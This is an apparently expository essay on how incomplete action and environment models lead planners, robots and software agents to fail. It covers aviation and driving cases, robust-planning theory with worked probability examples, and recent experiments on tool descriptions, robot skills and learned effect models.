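Tesla is right that its manual stated the main limits and that some drivers cause crashes no description would prevent. The NTSB found that the driver in a recent fatal crash in Texas had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). But the Williston data suggest that a driver can know a rule and still not follow it throughout a journey. A manufacturer that relies on drivers' constant attention therefore makes the same inaccurate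 assumption about people as Uber did in Tempe, even if its manual describes the car accurately.

### A function missing from the pilots' manual

Boeing made a similar assumption about professional pilots. Its 737 MAX airliner had an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did not make the aircraft autonomous, and it operated only while the pilots were flying by hand. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

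Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator. It also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within about 4 seconds. Congressional investigators reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the nose-down movement but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. The pilots on the real flights had to deal with a shaking control column and conflicting instrument readings as well as the nose-down movement.

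A description of MCAS in the manual might have saved the Lion Air flight, but the evidence is mixed. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. Boeing had told them nothing about MCAS, but with help from a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power to the motor it used and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew flew four months after Boeing had sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. They also cut the power, but they could not move the controls by hand at that speed and switched the power back on.

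Boeing's assumption that pilots would react quickly probably did more harm than leaving MCAS out of the manual. Boeing used that assumption to rate the danger of a false activation, and the rating allowed MCAS to depend on one sensor.

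## What planning theory says about acting on an incomplete description

Drivers and pilots can sometimes recognise that a description is wrong and rely on their own judgement, but a planner can rely only on its action model. Researchers in automated planning have studied what a planner can still do when the people who wrote the model know roughly where it may be wrong.

### How a correct planner produces a failing plan

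Suppose *M* is the delivery robot's action model and *W* is a complete and accurate list of what its actions need and do. Write *M*(π) for the situation in which a plan π should end according to *M*, and *W*(π) for the situation in which it really ends. A planner is correct if every plan it returns for a goal *G* satisfies

*G* ⊆ *M*(π),

which means that every statement in the goal is true at the end of the plan, according to the model. The nurse waiting for the tray needs *G* ⊆ *W*(π). That follows if *M* and *W* agree about what each action does at the point where the plan uses it. If they disagree about even one action, the plan may still work by luck, but nothing guarantees it.

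For example, if the model omits the fact that a door requires a badge, the nurse has the tray in *M*(π), but in *W*(π) the robot is still at the closed door. Conversely, if the model includes a badge requirement that the door doesn't have, and the robot has no way to get a badge, a correct planner will report that the delivery is impossible.

### Weighing the possible gaps

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets a modeller mark where an action model may be incomplete by listing each action's possible preconditions and effects alongside its known ones. In the paper's example, a modeller suspects that a robot's gripper has a fault that would stop it lifting heavy balls, and so lists "ball is light" as a possible precondition of picking up a ball. Each possible item *i* has a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1, the modeller's estimate of the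 probability that the item is real. If the modeller gives no estimate, the weight is 1/2.

A completion is one way of settling every possible item as real or not real. With *K* items there are 2^*K* completions, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that one of them is the true model. They also treat the items as independent. The probability *P*(*c*) of a completion *c* is therefore the product of *wᵢ* for every item that is real in *c* and 1 − *wᵢ* for every item that is not. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the completions in which it succeeds:

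*R*(π) = Σ *P*(*c*), over all completions *c* in which π reaches the goal.

Now give the delivery robot an arm, and let the plan be to grasp the tray, open the door, ride the lift and hand over the tray. The last step requires that the robot is holding the tray and has an accurate position. Three items are unsettled, each with probability 1/2:

- "Open door" may need a badge, which the robot lacks (a possible precondition).
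- "Ride lift" may make the robot lose its position (a possible deletion).
- "Grasp tray" may or may not result in the robot holding the tray (a possible addition).

The eight completions are equally likely. The table combines the four in which the grasp does not hold.

| Completions | Door needs badge | Lift loses position | Grasp holds | Original plan | Plus finding position again | Plus fetching a badge first |
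|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Yes | Works | Works | Works |
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Works | Works |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fails | Works |
| 4 | Either | Either | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| **Robustness** | | | | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Grasping the tray a second time would not help. Whether a possible effect occurs is unknown but fixed, so if this gripper cannot hold this tray, it will fail every time. If the grasp instead slipped at random half the time, at least one of two attempts would succeed with probability 3/4. The robot could reach the same 3/4 for the grasp by carrying a second gripper of a different design, with its own independent weight of 1/2.

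The weights affect which repair is worth making first. If the modeller is 90 per cent sure that the door needs a badge, the original plan's robustness falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. Adding a step to find the position again raises it only to 0.05, while adding a step to fetch a badge raises it to 0.25.

The independence assumption also affects the plan's probability of success. Suppose the hospital installed the badge lock and a new lift in the same renovation, so the robot faces either both problems or neither. The original plan then succeeds with probability 1/4 instead of 1/8. Nguyen and colleagues note that their definition could handle such dependencies, but they leave them out for simplicity.

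They also assume that an action whose preconditions are false changes nothing and that the robot then continues with the plan. This lets a later action make up for an earlier failure. In one of their examples, with two actions and three unsettled items of weight 1/2, the plan's robustness is 3/4 under this rule but would be 1/2 if any failed action ended the plan. The rule is convenient but optimistic for real machines, because a failed action can change the robot's situation. A robot that fails to board a lift, for example, may end up stuck across the threshold.

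### Finding a robust plan and what it costs

To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues translate the problem into one that existing planners can handle. Each unsettled item becomes a hidden fact, such as "this door needs a badge", which is true from the start with probability equal to the item's weight. Each action gets a separate set of effects for every combination of values its hidden facts can take. A planner then searches for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal with probability at least ρ, a chosen threshold, without any observations during execution. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a plan meets this threshold in the translated problem exactly when its robustness in the original problem is at least ρ.

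A modeller who wants the most robust plan can raise the threshold ρ until the planner finds nothing better. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) instead starts at ρ = 1 and lowers the threshold until the planner finds a plan.

The amount of computation grows quickly because each new item doubles the number of completions. Twenty items give about a million. In a later version of their paper, Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do proved that computing a plan's robustness is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula. No known method does this efficiently in every case.

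In their experiments, planning took minutes even on small problems. In one, robots had to load heavy containers onto trucks in two cities, and each of the five makes of robot had a 0.7 probability of being unable to lift them. The planner took about four minutes to find a plan with a robustness of at least 0.3, which had 48 actions. For a threshold of 0.4, it took nine minutes and returned a plan of 66 actions using all five makes, although two would have given a robustness of 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. In another experiment, with five unsettled items about satellite cameras, the planner failed to find a plan with a robustness of 0.7 within 15 minutes, although one existed. A current computer would be faster, but the number of possibilities would still double with each unsettled item.

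Later planners avoid the translation. *A Heuristic Approach to Planning with Incomplete STRIPS Action Models* (Nguyen and Kambhampati, 2014) calculates upper and lower bounds on robustness to guide the search. *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) reports that this approach handles much larger problems. It also extends the approach to use records of past successful plans, so the modeller has less to specify.

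*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) counts reasons for failure instead of completions. Its planner, DeFault, looks for the smallest sets of unsettled items that would be enough to make a plan fail. The delivery robot's original plan has three such sets, each with one item: the door needs a badge, the robot loses its position in the lift, or the grasp does not hold. Finding the position again removes the second. This count only approximates robustness, but it takes much less computation than counting completions.

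DeFault was tested against an ordinary planner that ignored the unsettled items, on problems with up to 10,000 of them. The version of DeFault that counted only single-item reasons for failure found the better plan 629 times, compared with 155 for the ordinary planner. But the ordinary planner solved 1,751 problems within the time limit, and this version of DeFault solved only 1,075. Another version, which counted every completion in which the plan fails, solved 1,005, and its plans were no better overall. An existing probabilistic planner solved only 232 of the problems after they were translated for it.

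### The optimistic assumption

Pereira and Meneguzzi (2018) point out in *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* that most planners for incomplete models start with optimistic assumptions. They assume that possible preconditions need not hold, possible additions always happen and possible deletions never do. Under these assumptions the delivery robot's original plan looks perfect, although it works in only one of the model's eight possible completions.

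A planner can reasonably start by testing whether a goal is reachable on the most favourable reading of an incomplete description. Weber and Bryce note that a goal out of reach on that reading is out of reach on every other. The approach becomes dangerous when the planner checks no other reading and returns the first plan that passes.

A pessimistic planner has the opposite problem and may reject plans that would have worked. Robertson (2012), in *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, describes a modular printer whose maker has not supplied full specifications, so the planner does not know whether an A4 sheet will jam it. If the planner assumes that every sheet causes a jam, it will probably conclude that the printing job is impossible. Robertson prefers a "cautiously optimistic" reading, in which the planner assumes that the printer stays clear but records that this depends on A4 sheets not jamming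 it. It can then compare plans by how many such assumptions could make them fail if wrong, as DeFault does.

### Definitive and possible plans

All these methods need either weights or a count, and a modeller may have no basis for saying that a lift is 50 per cent likely to confuse the robot. *Multi-Robot LTL Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Menghi, Garcia and colleagues, plans without probabilities. Its partial robot models mark three kinds of fact as unknown: whether a robot can move between two places, whether an action achieves its purpose, and whether two robots can meet at a given place. In the main example, robots clear debris from a damaged building, and nobody knows whether a passage has collapsed or whether one robot's tipping mechanism can unload debris of this size.

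A definitive plan uses only what is known to be available, so it succeeds whatever the unknowns turn out to be. A possible plan relies on at least one unknown. The software runs an ordinary planner twice, first treating every unknown as unavailable and then treating every unknown as available. If both runs produce plans, the software chooses between them using a rule the user has set. When a robot following a possible plan discovers that a passage is blocked, the software plans again.

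Menghi and colleagues simulated two robots in 54 scenarios, using maps of a robot competition and an apartment for elderly people. They compared their method with a planner that avoided everything unknown.

| Result of allowing possible plans | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mission succeeded where the cautious planner found no plan | 7 |
| Shorter route | 17 |
| Same length | 18 |
| Longer route, after a wrong guess | 12 |

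These proportions are weak evidence about real buildings, because the researchers placed the unknowns in pairs, one that would turn out well and one that would not. Planning took 33 minutes on average, compared with 7 for the cautious planner, mostly because the underlying planner was slow. A wrong guess in the simulation also only made the robot travel farther, whereas in a damaged building the robot could fall through an unsafe floor.

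The two categories, definitive and possible, are also coarse. Because the grasp is unsettled, the delivery robot has no definitive plan. Its original plan and the version with a badge and a position check both count only as possible, though one is four times as likely to succeed as the other. If a modeller can give even rough weights, they are probably worth using.

### Gaps that nobody has listed

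All these methods account only for gaps that somebody has listed. Nguyen and colleagues assume that a fact on none of an action's lists neither affects the action nor changes because of it. Suppose the corridor to the delivery robot's lift is wet and the robot slips there. If nobody listed "floor is dry" as a possible precondition, the calculation still gives the improved plan a robustness of 1/2, although its real chance of success is zero. Similarly, a plan can have a robustness of 1 just because its modeller never thought of anything that might go wrong.

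Listing a gap does not help if it is given the wrong weight. Ariane 5's engineers had identified the conversion that later overflowed, but they judged it safe, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. A robustness calculation based on their judgement would not have shown the risk.

Alternatively, Nguyen and colleagues mention that a modeller could list the known items and those known to be irrelevant, and treat everything else as possible. This catches omissions but can leave many more items unsettled. With 10 actions and 50 facts, each fact could be a precondition, an addition or a deletion of each action, giving up to 1,500 unsettled items. With most of their weights at the default of 1/2, nearly every plan would seem very unlikely to succeed. The method would still miss the wet floor if the model had no term for wetness, and testers have the same problem with conditions that nobody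 has thought of.

### What a robot can learn by acting

Trying an action can settle some of these items. Weber and Bryce built an agent, Goalie, that compares the situation before and after each action. If the delivery robot opens the door without a badge, the door evidently does not need one, and the original plan's robustness rises from 1/8 to 1/4. If the door stays shut and the badge is the only possible precondition the robot has not met, the door must need a badge. If two possible preconditions are unmet, the agent learns only that at least one of them is real.

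This reasoning also depends on the list being complete. If the door is jammed and nobody listed that possibility, Goalie's logic leads to the false conclusion that the door needs a badge. The robot would fetch one, and the door still wouldn't open.

Weber and Bryce tested Goalie with DeFault's plans and with optimistic plans, which ignored the unsettled items. In the longer tasks, of around 100 actions, DeFault's plans generally needed fewer actions and less replanning. But on problems that took more than ten seconds in total, the optimistic plans were often faster, sometimes by a factor of ten. Planning optimistically and replanning after failures may therefore be better where a failed action wastes only a little time, but it is a poor choice where a failure can damage the robot or injure somebody.

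A description can also become wrong after years of being right. *Adaptive Cognitive Agents*, by Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, addresses this for agents that follow plans a programmer wrote in advance. The agent logs what each recent action changed and whether the result matched the description. When an action's failures reach a set threshold, the agent rewrites the description of that action's effects and uses a planner to patch every plan that includes the action.

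In one example, an obstacle blocks a patrolling robot's route from point 0 to point 1, and the robot ends up at point 3 when it tries to get around it. After four failures, the agent changes the description of "move from 0 to 1" so that the action ends at point 3. The planner then adds a move from 3 to 1, and the patrol continues. If the logged outcomes differ, the agent gives more weight to recent ones. Suppose the two older failures ended at point 3 and the two latest left the robot at point 0. With weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from oldest to newest, ending at point 3 scores 3 and staying at point 0 scores 7, so the new description lists no effects.

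This agent records whatever changed, so unlike Goalie it does not need a list of possible effects. It can learn an effect that nobody foresaw if it can perceive the change and has a term for it. It has to fail several times first, which is usually acceptable for a patrol robot but was not possible for Schiaparelli, which had only one landing attempt.

Patching works only if the robot has another way to reach its goal. Stringer and colleagues simulated an agent moving between five points after one of its moves had started to end in the wrong place, and varied the chance that each extra route was available. At 10 per cent, the agent repaired the plan in 3 runs out of 10. At 60 per cent or more, it did so in 9 or 10. *Updating Action Descriptions and Plans for Cognitive Agents* (2023), an earlier manuscript of the same work, describes a trial, then still in progress, on a wheeled rover and says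 that sensor noise could affect the results. The method relies on accurate perception, since an agent that misjudges its position will write false descriptions.

The agent rewrites effects but not preconditions. If the hospital door needs a badge only at night, the robot would learn from several failed night deliveries that "open door" does nothing, when in fact the action needs a badge after a certain hour. Stringer and colleagues plan to let the agent learn such conditions. They also argue that a mistaken update does little harm because further mismatches would soon correct it, but this works only while the robot keeps using the action. A planner has no reason to choose an action whose description lists no effects, so the robot might never find out that the door opens in the morning.

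## Experiments with robots and software agents

Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can run the same task again with a different description. If the robot, the task and the rest of the software stay the same, a change in the result must come from the description. Only a few studies do this. Many change the scene instead, which shows what conditions a system depends on but not whether a wrong description, inaccurate perception or poor control caused the failure.

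### Tool descriptions for software agents

A software agent is a language model that performs tasks by calling other programs, called tools. Agents are the easiest systems to test for the effects of inaccurate descriptions, because a researcher can edit a tool's description without changing the tool. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone publish a server offering tools. The model receives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs, but not the code, so it cannot check the description until it tries the tool.

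Many of these descriptions are wrong or incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, examined 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of defect. On 3,449 servers (32 per cent), a description misstated the meaning of an input, and on 3,093 (29 per cent) it left out what a tool returns. The second defect corresponds to a missing effect in an action model.

The researchers then changed the tools' descriptions, but not the tools themselves, and measured how often language models selected each tool. Defects in describing what a tool does and when to use it made the largest difference, 11.6 per cent, followed by inaccuracies, at 8.8 per cent. When several servers did the same job, the models picked the one with a well-written description 72 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 20 per cent.

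Because the competing servers were equivalent, this experiment isolates the effect of the description, but only on the model's choice of tool. The model still has to fill in the inputs and interpret the output, and a description that gives an input the wrong meaning probably does the most harm at those steps. The models' preference reflected only the writing, so a server with a clear but exaggerated description might be chosen just as often. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone rewriting a description must avoid overstating what the tool can do. These tests measured only selection, so researchers still need to have agents complete whole tasks with the old and new descriptions to find out whether rewriting raises success.

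*AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) argues that tool descriptions should also cover side effects and error handling, and that vague descriptions lead agents to skip necessary tools or misread results. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with reasoning about design rather than measurements. If a tool named "check order" also confirmed the order, for instance, an agent that was only gathering information could buy something by accident, even though it chose the right tool and entered every input correctly.

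### Robots that call skills by name

A language model that plans for a robot picks skills such as "navigate" or "pick" by name in much the same way, and conventional control software carries them out. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026) tested such a system with OpenAI's o3 model on Mobipick, a wheeled robot with one arm. The prompt described the robot's abilities, the properties of objects and rules for safe operation.

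In one experiment, the robot had to take a loaded box from table 3 to table 2. It was allowed to put things down only on a surface it had already inspected, and it could not inspect a table while holding the box because turning its arm would tip out the contents. The prompt included these limits, and the robot correctly inspected table 2 before fetching the box.

In another experiment, a user asked for any tool that would work on a screw. According to the prompt, the screwdriver was harder to grasp than the power drill because it was small. The model chose the screwdriver anyway because it was lighter, and planned a movement that would have driven the arm into the table. The user pressed the emergency stop. The near miss occurred even though the description was accurate. Lima and colleagues repeated their safety rules in several parts of the prompt and still saw occasional violations.

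The researchers also adapted the system to a simulated farm robot in about a day, mostly by replacing the descriptions, and this ease of transfer makes the approach attractive. When asked to do a somersault, the farm robot correctly refused, but it then offered to drive in patterns that it could not perform either, even though the model had a complete list of permitted actions. The study gives no success rates, so it does not show how often any of this happens, and newer models may follow their descriptions more closely than o3.

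In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment, in simulation. Language models wrote programs for five tasks, such as hanging a wrench on a hook and dropping syringes into a disposal box, by combining skills from a library. Each general skill has a document explaining when it applies, what inputs it needs and how it can end. Each model could revise its program twice after seeing a report on how it had performed. The researchers compared eight models in ten settings, with five runs per task, and tested the programs on ten layouts that the models had not seen.

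Final success ranged from 44 per cent for DeepSeek V4 to 81 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 5 in its best setting, while programs written by people reached 82 per cent. Differences in the descriptions cannot explain the gap between the models, because all ten settings used the same skill library.

The study sorts failures into ten categories according to where they became visible.

| Where the failure appeared | Share of failures (%) |
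|---|---|
| Object not placed or inserted correctly | 49 |
| Planner found no workable grasp or path | 13 |
| Program ran out of steps | 10 |
| Object or part not found | 8 |
| Program stopped itself after a check | 7 |
| Grasp missed or lost | 6 |
| Hand did not reach the commanded position | 5 |
| Program error or misuse of a tool | 1 |
| Simulator or machine fault | 1 |
| Object placed correctly but not released or at rest | Less than 1 |

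The category "program error or misuse of a tool" includes calling a tool outside its documented limits. It made up 3 per cent of failures in the models' first programs and none after two revisions, so models with good documentation rarely broke the documented limits.

However, the categories do not show where a failure began. In the wrench task, programs often missed the hook because of a much earlier error in estimating the position of the wrench's ring. Models that received one report per attempt kept adjusting the final movement and reached 7 per cent success. When the report covered the result of each skill, they found the earlier mistake and reached 90 per cent. The table would list many of the original failures as bad placements, although an error in the environment model caused them.

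Chen and colleagues also varied how the reports described the scene. Average success was 19 per cent when a report gave only the outcome, and 30 per cent when it added the positions of objects in room coordinates. Success was 40 per cent when the same positions were given relative to other objects, and 52 per cent when labels for important parts, such as the ring and the hook, were added. The second and third reports contained the same information about the scene, so a complete description can still be hard for a particular model to use. A ten-point difference is only suggestive, though, because average success in the comparison of models had a standard deviation of up to 13 points between runs.

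None of these experiments gave a skill a false description. The closest test either hid the skills' code or removed the general skills and left only basic tools. Preliminary checks then found a crashing program in 7.4 of every 100 sessions, up from 3.6 in the experiment that compared models, where the code was readable. Reading the code may have let the models fill gaps in the documentation, but the test covered only 50 runs and combined the two restrictions.

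### Asking an agent what it can do

People who have no reliable description of an agent can try to work one out by querying the agent. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2021) proposed a way to do this when the agent's code is hidden, in *Asking the Right Questions*. Each query gives a starting situation and a plan. The agent runs the plan in its own simulator and returns the number of steps it could carry out and the resulting situation.

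The queries have to be well chosen because there are so many possible descriptions. Before an action, a condition may have to be true, have to be false, or not matter. The action may then make it true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. That gives 3 × 3 = 9 possibilities for each pair of action and condition. Three actions and five conditions make 15 pairs, so there are 9¹⁵, or about 200 trillion, possible descriptions.

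The method determines one detail at a time. It takes candidate descriptions that differ in that detail, finds a plan whose outcome would differ between them, asks the agent what the plan would do, and discards the candidates that contradict the answer. To learn whether the delivery robot needs a badge to open a door, the questioner could describe the robot standing at a closed door without one and ask what happens if it tries to open the door.

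This method works well for finding differences between a description and the agent's own software, but it cannot find errors in that software. If the robot's simulator has no badge lock, the robot will answer that it can open the door, and the resulting description will contain the same mistake. Like Weber and Bryce's agent Goalie, the method also depends on someone having listed the relevant conditions.

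### Training data as an environment model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements. It learns mostly from recorded demonstrations. If the camera position and table height are the same in every demonstration, the network can come to depend on them, even though nobody specified them in writing. In this sense the training data serves as its environment model, and developers have good reason to expect the robot to work only within the range of scenes the data covers.

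A VLA's dependence on the camera's position is spread through the network, so engineers can't correct it directly as they could a wrong entry on a map. They usually add demonstrations and retrain the model instead. A researcher applying the contributing-cause test to a VLA therefore has to change the training data and keep everything else the same, but most published tests change the scene.

Many of these experiments build on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks on which the best models succeed nearly every time. The standard test starts from scenes much like those in the training demonstrations. LIBERO-Plus, which Fei and colleagues published in 2025, alters seven features of these tasks: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting posture, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the sensor noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting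 posture cut success from 95 per cent to below 30. Rewording the instructions had little effect, and further tests suggested that this was because the models mostly ignored the instructions.

LIBERO-PRO (Zhou et al., 2025) similarly reports that models scoring above 90 per cent on the standard tasks fell to zero when the researchers combined changes to those tasks. Some models still made grasping movements when the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant object or gave a nonsensical instruction.

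The nonsense instructions are the most informative of these tests. If only the words change and the robot still moves the same way, it is not using the words. The camera tests are harder to interpret because a drop in success could mean that the demonstrations lacked the tested viewpoint, or that the network is generally poor at working out positions from images. Adding demonstrations from other viewpoints would help distinguish between these explanations.

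Some of the lost performance can be recovered without new training. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) put two existing policies, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, inside a system of agents called EMERGE-Policy. The system sets a completion test for each part of a task, applies it after the robot acts, and tries to repair failures. Results on LIBERO-Plus improved by 2.6 per cent with π0.5 and 11.7 per cent with Cosmos Policy. Because EMERGE-Policy adds planning, perception, checking and recovery together, the gains cannot be attributed to any one of them.

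High scores on LIBERO are also weak evidence of ability on other tasks. Qin and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in only 6.9 per cent of attempts on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model with no training for those tasks, succeeded in 22.5 per cent.

Programs written by language models seem to depend less on having seen similar scenes. In Chen and colleagues' gear task, none of the training scenes had a 24-tooth gear. The final programs scored 78 to 79 per cent with both that gear and a 20-tooth one, probably because they measured the gear they found instead of relying on an earlier one.

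Such programs can still contain a false assumption from training. In another experiment, the models first practised with the exact positions of all objects and then had to rely on camera images. In a kitchen task, this led to a grasp that needed more precision than the cameras could supply, and success was 33 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for programs developed with cameras from the start. In a threading task, the same practice raised success from 2 to 86 per cent. Practising with exact positions helped when the resulting method still worked with less precise information, and otherwise did harm. The individual figures are rough because each task had only three runs.

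### After a failed grasp

All these tests change the scene before the robot starts. A robot can also create an unfamiliar scene itself, for example by knocking over the object it was trying to pick up. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,178 such situations from real mistakes that models made on LIBERO tasks, then tested whether six models could finish the task from there.

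OpenVLA-OFT, one of the strongest models, completed 98 per cent of ordinary tasks in the group that tests different objects, but only 33 per cent after a failure. Its success depended heavily on how much the failure had changed.

| State after the failure | What the robot has to do | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene almost unchanged | Try again | 56 |
| Object has moved but is still usable | Adjust the movement | 42 |
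| Object is displaced so far that the task cannot continue | Restore it, then continue | 25 |
| Something else is now in the way | Clear it, then continue | 8 |

In the largest and most varied group of tasks, none of the six models recovered from the last kind of failure. Models often repeated the action that had just failed, as if the scene still matched the demonstrations, and this tended to make the scene worse. A failure detector could interrupt the repetition, but the model would still have to produce a suitable next action.

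Liu and colleagues tested whether the failures occur because the demonstrations contain few recoveries. Theirs is one of the few studies to change the training data and not just the scene. Four people recorded 3,184 recoveries by steering the robot by hand, and the researchers retrained two models with these added. OpenVLA-OFT improved by 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the group of tasks, and GR00T N1.5 by 0 to 7. Missing examples therefore explain some of the failures but apparently not most of them, although the recordings, which came from 413 situations, may have been too few or too similar.

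A further experiment varied how many movements the robot made before using a new camera image. A VLA usually produces a batch of movements and carries them all out before it uses a new image. As the batch grew from 4 movements to 32, recovery became less common in all four groups of tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that the age of the information matters, because a robot in the middle of a long batch is acting on an outdated picture of the scene, much as Shakey did when it drove towards a box that had moved.

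Two other results deserve more doubt. The study describes recovery as more stable in models that also learn to predict how their actions will change the scene. It measures stability as one minus the standard deviation of success across situations, so a model that failed every time would get a perfect score. The models with the best stability scores recovered less often than the others in most groups. OpenVLA-OFT and another model, π0, also have identical published figures for all four kinds of failure in the largest group, which may be a copying error. Small differences between models should therefore carry little weight.

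### Wrong effect or wrong simulator

The clearest evidence that a wrong description causes failures comes from a robot that learned its descriptions in simulation. In *Fail2Progress*, Huang, Alvina and colleagues (2025) used skill effect models, neural networks that predict what will be true after the robot performs a skill, such as "the cup is in the box". These models are a learned version of the effects column of an action model. The robot plans with their predictions and compares them with what it observes after each skill.

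When a robot's prediction doesn't match what happens, either the learned prediction or the simulator is probably wrong. Suppose the robot predicts that objects will stay in a box when it pushes the box, and one falls out. The robot rebuilds the scene in its simulator and repeats the push. If the object falls out in the simulator too, the simulator was right and the learned prediction was wrong. If the object stays in, the simulator differs from the physical world, which engineers call a simulation gap. The distinction matters because the remedy is to generate new training examples in the simulator, and if the simulator is wrong about the push, more examples will only reinforce the mistake.

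For failures of the first kind, Fail2Progress creates 20 simulated examples that resemble the failure and about which the current model is most uncertain, then trains the model a little further on them. The researchers compared this with other remedies on a task of organising objects on a table, with 300 simulated trials per method.

| Remedy | Success with the best of three effect models (%) |
|---|---|
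| None | 11 |
| 20 more general examples | 13 |
| 2,000 more general examples | 16 |
| Making a new plan after each failure | 24 |
| 20 examples targeted at the failure | 86 |

The other two effect models improved by similar amounts, from 10 to 80 per cent and from 8 to 72. The skills stayed the same and only the robot's predictions of their effects changed, so wrong predictions must have caused most of the original failures. The poor result for replanning supports the warning by Jazzaa and colleagues about making new plans from a faulty action model.

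The gain is so large partly because the new examples resembled the tests. In a different task, moving several objects at once, the retrained model succeeded in 87 per cent of trials with three objects and 71 per cent with seven, a number it had not trained on. On a real robot, it succeeded in about 80 per cent of trials, with ten trials for each number of objects. The success rate fell when the researchers added noise to the sensor data, which widened the gap between simulation and reality.

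Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some failures fit neither of the method's two categories. If a porter shut a door that the delivery robot had just opened, the door would stay open in the simulator. The robot would record a simulation gap, although nothing was wrong with its simulator or its predictions.

### Treating new knowledge as a guess

Fail2Progress corrects predictions about skills and relations that the robot already has terms for. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses missing facts. Its system, HUME, uses a language model to guess what the action model or map lacks, such as "there may be a plate in the fridge" or "this button may turn on the kitchen light". Each guess comes with a condition for checking it. The planner adds the check to the plan and heavily penalizes any action that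 relies on an unchecked guess, so the robot usually checks first. If the guess is wrong, the language model makes another and the robot plans again.

In one demonstration, a robot had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds without knowing how much time the "increase" button added. HUME's initial estimate was 10 seconds per press. The first press added only 5 seconds to the display, so the robot corrected its description of the button and reached 40 seconds. If it had relied on the initial estimate and started from zero, it would have pressed the button four times and set the timer to 20 seconds.

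The researchers also compared planners that used the same method of guessing but differed in whether they checked the guesses or treated them as facts. Checking led to more successes and more efficient routes, both in simulation and in a real home. Because the guesses came from the same source, this comparison comes close to isolating the harm of acting on an unchecked description. In the simulated block-building tasks, planners that could not add to their original description consistently failed.

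The real-world test covered only five tasks, with three attempts at each for every planner. When a skill failed by chance, the researchers repeated it until it worked, and they put dropped objects back by hand. This is reasonable for comparing planners, but a robot working alone would have lower success rates.

HUME also depends on the user's instruction to identify what is missing. It can infer from an order for a hot burger that it needs to know how to heat things. An order to take a tray to the ward does not mention the floor, so nothing in it would prompt HUME to check whether the floor was wet.

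### Adding physics that nobody supplied

One of these systems goes further than the others and can add a physical process missing from its simulator. In *EMPIRIC*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a simulator that handled ordinary motion and contact but left out things like glue, wind and the heating of water. When the robot's observations don't match the simulator's predictions, a language model first tries different values for quantities such as friction. If no values work, it writes new code to simulate the missing process.

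Two glued blocks may come apart on one lift and hold together on the next, although they look the same both times. The model can account for the difference by adding a hidden quantity, the time the blocks have been touching, and a rule that they bond once that time passes a threshold. It then estimates the threshold from the lifts so far.

Since the estimates are uncertain, EMPIRIC tries each plan in *K* simulated worlds with different plausible values. The estimated chance of success is

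*P*(π) = (1/*K*) Σ *Rᵢ*(π),

where *Rᵢ*(π) is 1 if the plan π succeeds in world *i* and 0 if it fails. A plan that works in 17 of 20 worlds scores 0.85. This resembles the robustness calculation by Nguyen and colleagues, with sampled values in place of listed completions. But EMPIRIC does not need anyone to list the gaps in advance, and if a plan's result depends on an uncertain value, the robot can run an experiment to measure it.

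Liang and colleagues tested seven versions of the robot's software in five simulated settings, with five runs in each. All seven versions used the same language model and skills.

| What the robot had | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No simulator | 16 |
| The incomplete simulator | 14 |
| A model of its own, written from scratch | 16 |
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| The complete and correct physics | 25 |

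EMPIRIC, which learned physics by experiment, had the same success rate as the version given correct physics. But it needed 74 per cent more steps to heat water, probably partly because it had to learn the physics. The gap between 14 and 25 suggests that missing physics caused many failures, but it may not explain the whole gap, since the version with the incomplete simulator apparently also lacked EMPIRIC's methods for estimating uncertain values.

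Some failures came from inaccuracies in the robot's description of itself. In one task, the robot had to stop a rolling ball by switching on a fan that blew in the opposite direction. Several versions underestimated how long the robot takes to reach the switch, and the ball rolled off the platform. In one run, EMPIRIC measured the delay and accounted for it in its plan.

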